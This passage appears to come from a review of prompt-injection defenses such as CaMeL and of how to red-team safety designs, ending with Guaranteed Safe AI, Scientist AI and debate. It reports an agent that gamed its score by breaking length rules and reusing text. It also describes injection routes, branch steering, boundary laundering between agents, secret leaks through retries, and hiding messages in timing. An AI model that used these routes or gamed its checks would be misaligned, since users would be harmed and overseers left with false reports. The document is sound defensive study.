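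Willison (2025) acknowledged in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the flaw was new to him. The 2023 scenario could not have exposed it, because that scenario ended with a summary on the owner's screen and no tool acted on the quarantined model's answer. A reader could still have found the flaw on paper by tracing each of that model's answers to the step that uses it.

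*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* confirms a closely related fault with machine-checked proofs. If the quarantined model reads both the owner's private notes and a stranger's email before drafting a reply, it can quote the notes in the reply, and the plan will send them.

### CaMeL's tags and policies

The DeepMind researchers' own system, CaMeL, keeps the two models but has the privileged one write its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, the tags record where a value came from and who may read it. A value calculated from other values carries their history. Before each tool call, a policy written as a small piece of ordinary code checks the tags and allows or refuses the call. Because Bob's address came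 from the notes, a policy could refuse to send the document unless the address was already on the owner's trusted list, or it could have the assistant ask the owner first.

Schneier on Security's *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025) said CaMeL seemed "like an important advance". Willison called it the first defense against prompt injection to claim strong guarantees, though he admitted some partiality because it built on his 2023 post. CaMeL's designers were more cautious. They wrote that prompt injection was not fully solved, that somebody had to write and maintain the policies, and that owners asked to approve too many actions might stop reading the requests. Willison had dismissed approval requests in 2023 for that reason, so CaMeL's repair of his design partly depends on the approvals that design was meant to avoid.

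CaMeL also checks each call only when the plan reaches it. Most of a long plan can therefore run before the interpreter refuses a step, and no policy can require a later action, such as closing a security ticket. Nikolaou and colleagues added a check that follows every path through the plan before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the planner gets that path as a counterexample and tries again. The check approximates loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

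### Leaks between the tags

The tags protect data only if the interpreter never loses track of where a value came from. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found several ways that CaMeL's interpreter loses track.

One gap in CaMeL's tracking appears when a program skips a step. Suppose a program sets a flag to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if the owner's bank balance is low. When the balance is low, CaMeL tags the changed flag as depending on the balance. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL leaves the flag untagged, even though anyone who sees that it is still "yes" can infer that the balance is high. A later step can then act on the flag without triggering a policy. Computer scientists described this problem in the 1970s.

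Another leak is outside the interpreter, in an ordinary loop that gets a new plan from the privileged model when one fails. Nothing tracks what this loop reveals. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one yes-or-no answer about it, and an attacker who could cause enough retries could recover the whole secret. Garby and colleagues also found that inserting an untrusted value into longer text made CaMeL treat the value as trusted.

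CaMeL's designers had called a formal treatment of their system a crucial direction for further work. Garby and colleagues supplied one for a language of their own, the LLMbda calculus, in which every value carries a label and every operation passes labels on. They proved in Lean that secrets cannot affect what an outsider sees, except by making a program stop without a result. To state this exactly, let μ(*q*) be the probability that the outsider sees result *q* when the owner has one secret, and ν(*q*) the probability when the owner has another. Their condition is equivalent to

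Σ max(μ(*q*), ν(*q*)) ≤ 1, summed over every result *q*.

If the program always finishes, each set of probabilities adds up to 1, so the condition holds only when the two sets are identical and the outsider learns nothing. Suppose instead that the program always answers "done" with the first secret, but with the second it answers "done" 90% of the time and otherwise stops without a result. The sum is still 1, so the theorem allows it. If the program answered "refused" in the other 10% of cases, the sum would be 1.1, which the theorem rules out.

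The theorem covers every program in the language, including code that a model writes during a run. It also applies to the interpreter that actually calls the model, so the proof is closer to the running software than the WPA2 proofs were. The guarantee still depends on programmers labeling each source of data correctly and putting checks on the dangerous tools.

### The cost in completed tasks

Garby and colleagues also built an agent in their language, called Randori, and compared it with CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks in AgentDojo, running each task three times. They also ran the benchmark's nine attacks against every task. These results are for the two models they tried with both agents:

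| Agent | Tasks completed, GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed, MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 32 of 48 | 34 of 48 | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 588 |
| Randori | 36 of 48 | 31 of 48 | 2 of 864 |

Turning on the policies cut CaMeL's usefulness nearly in half, though the size of the drop is uncertain because there were only 16 different tasks. The attack figures for CaMeL leave out runs that never finished. Randori enforced only some of CaMeL's policies, so the comparison doesn't show that Randori gives the same protection with less loss of usefulness.

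With a third model included, Randori resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. That is a good result on a static test, but CaMeL resisted more than 99% of the same kinds of attack with its policies off. In about two-thirds of the task and attack pairs, the attacker needed a tool that a sensible plan for the task would never use. Attacks this weak show little about how much the policies would help against a determined attacker.

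Randori does better than CaMeL on ordinary tasks partly because its plans may endorse a value, which means they declare in advance that a piece of untrusted data can count as trusted. Without endorsement, an agent cannot pay a bill described in a file, because the file is untrusted and the payment tool accepts only trusted details. Randori completed five or six fewer of the 48 runs on the two models tested without endorsement. Endorsement also allowed both successful attacks, in which the owner had told the agent to read a file and pay as it directed, and the attacker had replaced the file. Labels cannot distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one, and CaMeL's threat model had already excluded this case. The proofs still guarantee that endorsing a value cannot release the owner's secrets.

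One attack that succeeded against CaMeL without policies would have been hard to predict from the design. The owner asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file precisely. The privileged model wrote a plan with a branch for each available tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. The model had written the plan before reading anything untrusted, as the design required, but the attacker could still use any tool.

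Other tests give very different figures for how many tasks CaMeL completes. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) cites CaMeL's original result on all of AgentDojo, where it completed 77% of tasks and an undefended agent completed 84%. When *SecureClaw* (2026) reran the full benchmark, CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30%), while SecureClaw and another rival each completed 59. SecureClaw's designers had a reason to want that result and had to adapt CaMeL's code to run it, so 30% may be too low for a carefully tuned version. Even so, a buyer should not plan on losing only the 7 percentage points that CaMeL's designers reported.

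Some of the loss comes from the basic design rather than the policies. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) points out that neither the Dual LLM pattern nor CaMeL lets the quarantined model return any context to the privileged model. The privileged model therefore can't revise its plan, and neither can a plan-then-execute assistant.

Results for CaMeL may not apply to products that borrow its name or general approach. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a rough "CaMeL-style" control on five models and found no measurable fall in attack success, but it limits that conclusion to its own adaptation.

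### Steering a plan from the screen

CaMeL was easiest to use with tools that had fixed names and predictable outputs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied it to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The privileged model has to plan before any model reads the screen, so it writes a branch for each thing that might appear. Plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 on AgentDojo.

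The protected agent worked better than one might expect. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection, it completed 28% with one attempt at each and 57% with five. Better planning models helped most, so protection may reduce performance less as models improve.

But every branch depends on the quarantined model's description of the screen. An attacker who controls an advertisement can make it resemble a cookie notice, and the plan's routine for closing such notices will click on it. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. The attacker adds no instructions and only chooses among steps already in the plan. They tried two extra checks, one that compared the screen with the page's underlying code and one that consulted a second model. The first stopped a simple kind of advertisement, but their attacks got past both.

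CaMeL's policies fixed the 2023 flaw involving Bob's address, but they don't carry over easily to agents that click on a screen. Foerster and colleagues left them out because enforcing a policy requires knowing what an action does, and the same click can log in, delete a file or open a malicious site. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes controlling the web requests that each branch may send, which are more definite than clicks for a policy to check.

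### Safe agents in an unsafe team

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents. In October 2026, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* whether a team of agents is safe if CaMeL protects every member. They built a team with a coordinator, an agent that reads a database and an agent that sends messages. The owner asked the team to send a colleague a summary of some job applicants' details, and the researchers planted an instruction in the database.

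The database agent and the coordinator both treated the planted text as data, so neither changed its plan. The coordinator then put the summary, which contained the planted text, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treats the coordinator's requests as instructions from its owner, so its privileged model read the planted text and added a step that sent the details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because text that is untrusted in one agent becomes trusted in the next.

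They also proved that the problem is general. Suppose one agent can read untrusted text and pass work to another. If the agents are flexible enough to use the result of one step in the next, some request will make the first agent include that text in its instructions to the second, so the second agent's plan will depend on untrusted text. A similar argument applies when an agent returns untrusted text to the agent that called it. Protecting each agent separately therefore cannot protect every request to the team.

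Multi-CaMeL, the proposed repair, gives agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The receiving agent's privileged model gets the names of the data but not the contents, as in Willison's original design.

The researchers adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents and ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% represents about nine runs out of 4,745, all cases of boundary laundering. A tester with only those figures might have dismissed the nine as noise, but the researchers could demonstrate the flaw directly by building an example. Multi-CaMeL's zero comes from the same fixed attacks, which also never succeeded against GPT-5.5 without protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues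 warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 would resist adaptive attacks.

On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. The team ran all these tests without data policies, so the figures exclude any further losses from stopping a stranger from changing an address. Multi-CaMeL also has the skipped-step leak, because it runs on an extended version of CaMeL's interpreter, but it avoids the retry leak by not retrying.

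### Which faults were visible on paper

A careful reader could have found most of these faults in the written design without running anything, though that is easy to say in hindsight. Willison apparently didn't learn of the flaw in his plan for two years, and it appeared in a paper by people who were designing a replacement. Building a system forces its designers to decide where an address comes from, what happens after a failed attempt and how one agent talks to another, and several of the faults were in those decisions. The size of the performance penalty could only be found by measuring it.

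| Stage | Evidence | Fault found | Could a careful reader have found it on paper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual LLM pattern, 2023 | Argument and one scenario | Owners can be tricked into copying data out, and one programming mistake can defeat the separation | Yes, Willison did |
| Design of CaMeL, 2025 | Analysis of a second scenario | A stranger's text can change an address inside a correct plan | Yes, by tracing each value to the tool that uses it |
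| Benchmark runs of CaMeL, 2025 and 2026 | Ordinary tasks and fixed attacks | The policies block many legitimate tasks | Yes, but not how many |
| The same runs with policies off | One successful attack | The privileged model can write a plan that lets a file choose any tool | Probably not |
| CaMeL for computer screens, 2026 | A working version and attacks designed for it | A false picture of the screen can steer the plan between its branches | Yes, but not that both extra checks would fail |
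| Study of CaMeL's interpreter, 2026 | Close reading of the code and a formal language for comparison | Skipped steps and repeated attempts can reveal secrets | Only with the interpreter's exact rules and the code around it |
| Teams of CaMeL agents, 2026 | A working attack, a proof and a benchmark | Untrusted text becomes a trusted instruction when it passes between agents | Yes, by asking who counts as each agent's owner |

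## Running a first attack test

An author who builds a small version of a design and has other people attack it can find many of its faults within weeks. The usual starting point is a checklist that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019 for people testing image classifiers. They included each item because they knew of several flawed tests whose flaws it would have exposed. They also warn that the list is "neither necessary nor sufficient", because a useless defense could satisfy every item, while adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses they knew, did not satisfy them all.

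The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, gives similar advice in *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025). It asks developers to state what the safeguards must prevent and who the attackers are, describe the safeguards, gather evidence, plan to repeat the assessment, and decide whether the evidence is enough. The two documents contain most of what the email gate's author needs for a first test.

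### Build the part that carries the claim

The proposal depends on the gate being able to determine whether an outgoing message fits the owner's request. To test this, the author needs the gate, an assistant that writes messages, an invented inbox and a mail tool that records messages instead of sending them. The test version doesn't need real accounts or a pleasant interface, and a programmer with an AI coding agent could probably build it in a few days.

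The test version needs every route by which mail can leave, including a calendar if the finished assistant will have one. Attackers should also attack the assistant and the gate together, because a tester who only feeds the gate a list of suspicious messages would miss an email that gets the assistant to write a harmful reply that looks routine.

The author then stops changing the design. If the author rewrites the gate's instructions to block a successful attack, the earlier results no longer apply to it. Athalye and colleagues advise ending with another round of attacks adapted to the change.

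### Set the pass mark first

The proposal's author should write down what result would count as failure before anyone attacks it, because a bad result is easy to explain away afterwards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer who first sets the largest risk it will accept. The developer measures how much effort attackers need to get past the safeguards, estimates the remaining risk from that, and does not release the system if the risk exceeds the limit. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025) recommends this kind of threshold because it makes release decisions transparent.

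No test can confirm that the gate stops every possible attack, so the pass mark has to be a rate. Suppose testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the chance of seeing 300 failures is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

This equals 5% when *p* is just under 1%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. The limit applies only to the kind of attack they tried, so testing 300 blunt orders to forward invoices doesn't show how often polite requests from a fake supplier would succeed.

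A 1% success rate is not low if the attacker can keep writing. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Three hundred failures are therefore compatible with a gate that a patient attacker would usually beat.

Suppose the author wants to claim that an attacker who sends 100 emails has less than a 5% chance of success. If the emails were independent, each would need a success rate below about 0.05%, and testers would have to see about 5,800 failures in a row to show it. A better method is to count a whole campaign of 100 emails as one trial. If 59 campaigns all fail, the testers can make the same claim, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. This takes about as many emails (5,900), but the attacker can now learn from each reply without invalidating the calculation. The campaigns still have to be independent of one another, so testers should use several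 attackers who don't share what they learn.

A smaller test can refute a claim, but it provides little support for the claim if every attack fails. For example, ten campaigns without a success would show only that the success rate per campaign is below about 26%.

### Let the attackers learn

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how much attackers gain from repeated attempts. They had three AI models attack one another in 21 invented jobs, such as answering support tickets or deciding whether a conference should accept a paper. The attacker controlled one piece of text, such as a ticket or an author's reply to reviewers, and could revise it for up to 15 rounds. The attacker saw the defender's earlier answers, but the defender had no memory of earlier rounds.

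| Defending model | Attacks that succeeded in the first round | Attacks that succeeded within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

A tester who had stopped after one round would have judged all three models almost perfectly secure.

In a separate experiment on three of the jobs, attackers had 15 attempts each. Those who could see their earlier attempts and the defender's answers won 13 of 36 contests (36%), while those who could not see them won none of 36. From the second result alone, a tester would put the chance of winning a contest below about 8%. Testing only with independent attempts can therefore badly underestimate what a real attacker would achieve.

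Attackers with the same instructions succeeded 57% of the time when the defending models could not remember earlier rounds, but only 31% of the time when they could. Testers should therefore give the email assistant the memory it will have in use.

The test also has to use the task named in the claim. With Opus as the attacker, forged review scores got Gemini to accept a paper in 47 of 60 contests, GPT-5.4 in one, and Opus in none. But Opus revealed a previous user's secret in 38 of 60 contests, compared with 14 for GPT-5.4 and 12 for Gemini. The gate's author could not tell which model to use from an average over many tasks.

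### Choose, pay and inform the attackers

By Kerckhoffs's principle, the testers attacking the gate should know how it works, including its instructions and the model it runs on. As Clymer and colleagues point out, they also need at least the resources of a real attacker, including the internet and other AI models. Real attackers may spend far more time than a test allows. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests compensating by giving testers advantages, such as a less strict version of the safeguards. It also recommends keeping testers separate from the designers.

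Attackers need a reason to try hard. In Clymer and colleagues' plan, hired testers receive a wage, plus a bonus for finding weaknesses, while members of the public earn money only when they succeed. Testers should not own shares in the company, because a successful attack could delay the product. The developer also drops testers who do much worse than the rest, since bored attackers stop looking for new ideas.

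The author should state the attackers' budget in emails, hours and money, and record how their success grows as they spend it. Blocking a tester's account would waste paid time, so Clymer and colleagues instead record each time the system would have blocked the tester, and add the time a real attacker would need to get a new account. For the email gate, the equivalent is the time needed to start writing from a new address.

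An easy first step is to try attacks that defeated similar filters, since unmodified old attacks have defeated many new defenses. People and automated attackers should then look for new ones. Jain and colleagues found that three attacking models together discovered 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, though together they had three times the budget. AI attackers may refuse to write some attacks that human testers would try.

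Testers should count a scenario as a failure for the gate if any attacker succeeds in it. Suppose two attackers each succeed in 10 of 50 scenarios, with no overlap. Each attacker has a success rate of 20%, but the gate has failed in 40% of the scenarios.

### Count the wanted mail that the gate stops

The author should also run a fixed set of ordinary requests with and without the gate, and choose a pass mark for how many the protected assistant must still complete. If the gate has an adjustable threshold, the author should report how both results change as it becomes stricter. Otherwise the report could pair a security figure from a strict setting with a usefulness figure from a lenient one.

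The sample also has to be large enough to detect a meaningful loss of usefulness. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the models to distrust later additions that contradicted the original material. In six jobs, this reduced the attack success rate from 41% to 26%. It stopped every attack that relied on forged authority in two of the jobs, but did nothing to protect the previous user's secret. An AI judge rated 22 of 30 ordinary answers helpful without the paragraph and 23 of 30 with it. That makes a collapse in usefulness unlikely, but 30 answers are too few to reliably distinguish no loss from a loss of 10 percentage points.

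### How a weak test gives itself away

If every attack fails, either the gate is good or the attacks are bad. Several signs suggest that the testers did not try hard enough or that something went wrong.

| Sign | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The attack also fails with the gate switched off | The attack is weak or the assistant resists it unaided, so the gate deserves no credit |
| Giving the attacker more power brings no more success | The attack has a fault |
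| Doubling the number of attempts still raises the success rate | The testers stopped too early |
| Attackers who can see more do worse than those who can see less | The extra information is misleading the search, as hidden gradients did with image defenses |
| The designer used the same attacks to build the gate | The gate may recognize those attacks and miss others |
| A broader definition of success finds many more failures | The reported rate leaves out some of the harm |

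An attacker who can change an image without limit should eventually fool an image classifier every time. If that attacker still fails, the attack program probably has a bug. A similar check for attacks on the email gate is to let attackers read its verdict and reasons after each attempt. If an automated attacker was already failing and this feedback doesn't help, it may not be using the feedback properly.

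The test should also include enough attempts for the success rate to level off. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, the overall success rate rose from 9.0% after 10 rounds to 11.4% after 15. It had not leveled off, so the published rates are best read as minimums.

Carlini and colleagues also recommend trying a new attack on a system with a deliberate weakness. The gate's author could build a version that approves any message containing the word "delivery". If the automated attacker cannot find that weakness in 100 emails, its failure against the real gate is very weak evidence that the real gate is secure.

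Scoring can also hide failures. One job in *Adaptive Adversaries* required the model to keep details about a supplier confidential. The main scoring rule found no leaks in 45 contests, but a search of everything the models wrote found protected text in 24. Some of these cases may have been harmless, because the model could have been repeating text the attacker had supplied. Somebody has to read such cases before reporting zero leaks.

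### Publish enough for a stranger to repeat it

Carlini and colleagues ask designers to release the code and the exact model they tested, with a single command that runs the whole defense. Without these, an attacker may spend most of their time rebuilding the defense from its description. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 image defenses as attacking them. The email gate's author should also publish the gate's instructions, the invented inbox, the ordinary requests, the scoring program and every attempted attack, including those that failed.

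Other people can use the saved attacks to check the results, but they still need to try new ones. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful series of messages three times against each model. The attacks worked in 67% of trials on the model they had originally beaten and in 12% of trials on the other models. A failed replay therefore doesn't prove that an attack never worked, and resisting old attacks developed against another model is only weak evidence that a new assistant is secure.

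### AI agents as attackers

AI agents can now do much of the work of a test. In *Claudini* (March 2026), agents wrote and improved programs that search for attacks on language models. They started with 33 earlier methods and a fixed computing budget, then went through about 100 rounds of proposing a change, running it and reading the result. Their best method got past a safety filter in 80% of test cases, compared with 48% for the best earlier method. The agents' best methods, developed on unrelated models, also succeeded every time against a large version of MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The best earlier method succeeded against it in 82% of cases.

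*Claudini* argues that surviving this kind of automated attack should be the minimum for a credible claim. That standard is reasonable for a defense whose model an attacker can download, but it does not transfer directly to an email gate that runs on a company's private model, because these attacks need the model's gradients. Surviving the attack would also be limited evidence, since the agents mostly combined and tuned existing ideas.

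Testers also have to watch for cheating by the agents. In one run, an agent that could find no more real improvements made its attack text longer than the rules allowed and reused text from earlier successes. Its score improved during development but not on the cases the researchers had held back. Anyone who uses agents to test a gate should keep some scenarios hidden and check successes with a program the agents can't alter.

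OpenAI has trained a model specifically for attack testing. In *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), an attacking model and several defending models train against each other through self-play. The attacker earns a reward when its prompt injection works, and a defender earns one when it resists and finishes its original task. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new methods. Training it against several defenders discouraged it from relying on one trick.

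GPT-Red queries its target and does not need gradients. In scenarios from a public competition, it found more successful attacks than human participants, though Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack it would miss. It also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine business in OpenAI's office. After practicing in a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

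OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The new model resisted every saved human attack from the competition, but GPT-Red still succeeded in up to 4% of its attempts in the same setting.

### Whether a test is still too expensive

Training GPT-Red took about as much computing as OpenAI uses in the later stages of training a leading model, which no individual author could afford. But a first test can use ordinary models with suitable instructions, as Jain and colleagues did. Their main experiment of 945 contests used about 26,400 model calls and roughly 110 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). They did not record the cost, but it would be about $550 at an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens.

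The email test would have longer contests. If the attacker reread its whole history before each new email, 59 campaigns might use about 350 million tokens, or $1,750 at the same price. Ten campaigns would cost about $300. These rough estimates exclude wages, and skilled human attackers would cost considerably more. Even so, a small automated test costs little compared with the months of work an author may put into a paper.

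Cost is therefore a poor excuse for not testing a design made from existing models and ordinary software. It is a better excuse if the design requires training a large model from scratch. If the design is meant to control AI systems that do not exist yet, cost is not the main obstacle. An author with no money or programming experience can still publish a precise specification, a pass mark and a set of scenarios so that somebody else can run the test.

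If a design is easy to test but a reader finds no test of it, they should trust it somewhat less. The author may never have tried to break it, or may have broken it and left that out. The reader can easily ask the author which happened.

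## Judging designs that cannot yet be tested in full

Some safety designs are meant for AI systems more capable than any that exist, and others need a part that nobody knows how to build. Nobody can run a full attack test of such a design today, but researchers can usually test one component, try the idea on a weaker system, or set a practice problem whose answer they already know. Three well-known proposals show how much this partial evidence can establish.

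### Guaranteed Safe AI

Suppose an AI system decides how much electricity each power station on a grid should produce. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes letting the system act only when its decision can be proved safe. This requires three components. A world model describes mathematically how the grid responds to each decision. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, for example that the chance of a blackout in the next hour stays below one in a million. A verifier checks a proof that the decision meets the specification according to the world model.

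Nobody knows exactly how the grid will behave, so the world model can be a set of possible models. If *a* is the proposed decision, *W* is one model in the set and δ is the largest acceptable risk, the verifier has to establish that

max over *W* of *P*(harm | *a*, *W*) ≤ δ.

The AI system itself can be as opaque as any language model, because the proof is about its decision.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide. World models range from trained simulators that nobody can inspect to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of a pool of human judges to a complete description of everything people might want. An author who promises "guaranteed safety" should therefore say which version of each component the guarantee depends on.

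The proof is only as good as the model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a decision proved safe for *n* steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of error, the chance of making no errors is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. Guarantees over short periods are therefore much easier to believe.

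### Whether the world fits in the model

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that formal proofs can only cover a simplified picture of the world. Engineers formally verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but their proof covered only the program's logic. It did not guarantee a safe landing or rule out a faulty transistor in the computer.

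Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be reliable without being exact. A model that only puts a temperature below 50 degrees may be right even though it cannot predict the temperature. Human behavior is hard to predict, so the model can list many possible actions, and the decision must be safe for all of them. A monitor can also compare the model with what happens and hand control to a simpler backup system when they don't match.

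One critic, who had been offered co-authorship of the 2024 paper, replied that useful models of this kind are not feasible, and that a monitor would be pointless if anyone really had a guarantee. The objection to monitors seems unfair, since a proof can be correct while its model is wrong, and a monitor can catch that error. The doubt about usefulness is more serious. A model that assumed people might do anything would be safe to rely on, but the verifier could approve hardly any decisions. A demonstration would have to report how much useful work the verifier approves, as a test of the email gate would.

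Biology is a harder case. To show that a virus cannot infect people, Ammann suggests checking each of its proteins against every protein on the surface of human cells. Ammann accepts that this would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that proofs about biology would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, defends a narrower claim. The proof would show that no AI system could make a DNA synthesis machine produce a sequence that a biosafety board had not approved. Engineers could plausibly prove this, because the board would judge which sequences are safe.

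Even in a world made entirely of software, safety proofs have limits. A commenter on Dickson's post pointed out that a program can carry a proof about its own behavior, but not a proof that its ordinary-looking requests will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. The second proof would require a complete description of every server the program might contact.

A capable system could also hide a message in a decision that passes the check. To prevent this, Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the approved solution is the only one. The system can then either give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. A reader noticed that the time the system takes to answer could convey more. This counterexample took little effort to find, and it is useful because it shows that the proof would have to cover the hardware's timing too.

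The approach fits areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Ammann does not consider it promising for chatbots, so the email assistant would be a poor candidate. Another reader asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain after excluding the areas it doesn't suit, and any funder should want an estimate.

### What ARIA has built

The critic who doubted the approach also called it "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project. A defender replied that the paper was less than a year old and that projects funded by ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, should serve as tests.

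ARIA has backed its Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. It originally planned to build a "gatekeeper" from a world model, a specification and a verifier, show that it worked in safety-critical areas, and so build consensus that powerful AI should act only through such gatekeepers. ARIA has since changed the programme's direction and stopped selecting a team for its machine-learning work. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that probably none of the applicants would have been selected, because ordinary AI models were likely to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

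The £18 million set aside for that work went to software tools for writing models and checking proofs. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, reports that the agency also cancelled a planned second round of applications in physical systems. The agency had hoped that developers might not release dangerous general-purpose models openly, but concluded that events had proved this wrong. Ammann's programme thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on proof tools and cybersecurity, and is due to finish at the end of 2027.

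The programme has so far produced mostly theory, tools still under development and early application work. A team studying pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of their processes. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists theory projects on subjects such as modeling uncertainty and certifying AI agents, some finished and others still active. In late 2025, Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between pieces of critical infrastructure. ARIA has also offered money for adversarial evaluation, which would give outsiders a reason to attack what the programme builds.

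None of this is strong evidence against the gatekeeper design, since ARIA changed course because its forecasts were wrong, not because a gatekeeper had failed a test. But it leaves the critic's request unanswered. A verified firewall would be good evidence that AI can help prove things about software, but very little evidence about whether anyone can write a world model of an economy or a specification of harm, which are the parts critics doubt most.

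### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, another co-author of the 2024 paper, has proposed Scientist AI, a system that makes predictions but has no goals (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, 2025). Unlike the agent with the shutdown button, this system would have no reason to resist being switched off, provided that training produced one that only estimates probabilities.

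Scientist AI would generate many theories that explain the available data and weigh them by how probable they are. One intended use is as a guardrail for an ordinary agent. Before the agent acts, the predictor estimates the chance of harm, and the software blocks the action if the estimate is too high. If *a* is the action, *D* the data and *T* a theory, the estimate is

*P*(harm | *a*, *D*) = Σ *P*(harm | *a*, *T*) × *P*(*T* | *D*), summed over every theory *T*.

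Suppose one theory has a 98% probability and implies that an action is harmless, while another has a 2% probability and implies certain disaster. The estimated risk is 2%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit blocks the action. A system that relied only on the most probable theory would have allowed it.

Nobody can do this calculation exactly for a realistic number of theories. Dalrymple and colleagues describe training a neural network to pick theories in proportion to their probability, and expect its choices to approach the correct proportions as it gets larger and trains for longer. Ammann concedes that this kind of guarantee doesn't make any particular estimate trustworthy, because the search may have missed something important. If the network never finds the 2% theory in the example, the estimated risk falls to zero and the guardrail does not prevent the disaster.

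Another objection is that a good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. A programmer could repeatedly ask which action is most likely to make a company rich, and have other software carry out each answer. The predictor would still have no goals, but the combined system would behave as if it had them. People also act on forecasts, so a predictor could make some of its own forecasts come true. Its training must not reward it for that. The guardrail also needs a definition of harm, which is as hard to write here as for Guaranteed Safe AI.

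Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea. Part of the claim can be tested on small systems. Researchers could build an artificial world with few enough theories that they can calculate every probability exactly, then measure how far the network's estimates differ from the exact values. They could also pay attackers to find harmful actions that the guardrail rates as safe. Attackers would look for the cases where a theory is missing, so a low average error would be weak evidence on its own. It would be much harder to show that a very capable predictor had not acquired goals during training.

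### Debate as a proof about ideal players

Debate has gone further from theory to experiment. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge who may be unable to answer it alone. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so the honest side usually wins.

The argument for this comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory they require. Suppose a game lasts 20 moves, with ten possibilities at each move. A judge who wanted to know which side can force a win might have to examine 10²⁰ sequences. If each debater picks the best moves for one side, the judge only has to follow one sequence of 20 moves and see who wins. The general form of such a question is

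∃*x*₁ ∀*x*₂ ∃*x*₃ … φ(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …).

The question is whether there is a first move such that, for every reply, there is a next move, and so on, that makes the final statement φ true. One debater chooses the moves marked ∃, the other chooses those marked ∀, and the judge checks only φ.

A judge with limited time who hears from one adviser can settle the problems in NP, the class of problems whose answers are quick to check. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE is almost certainly much larger than NP.

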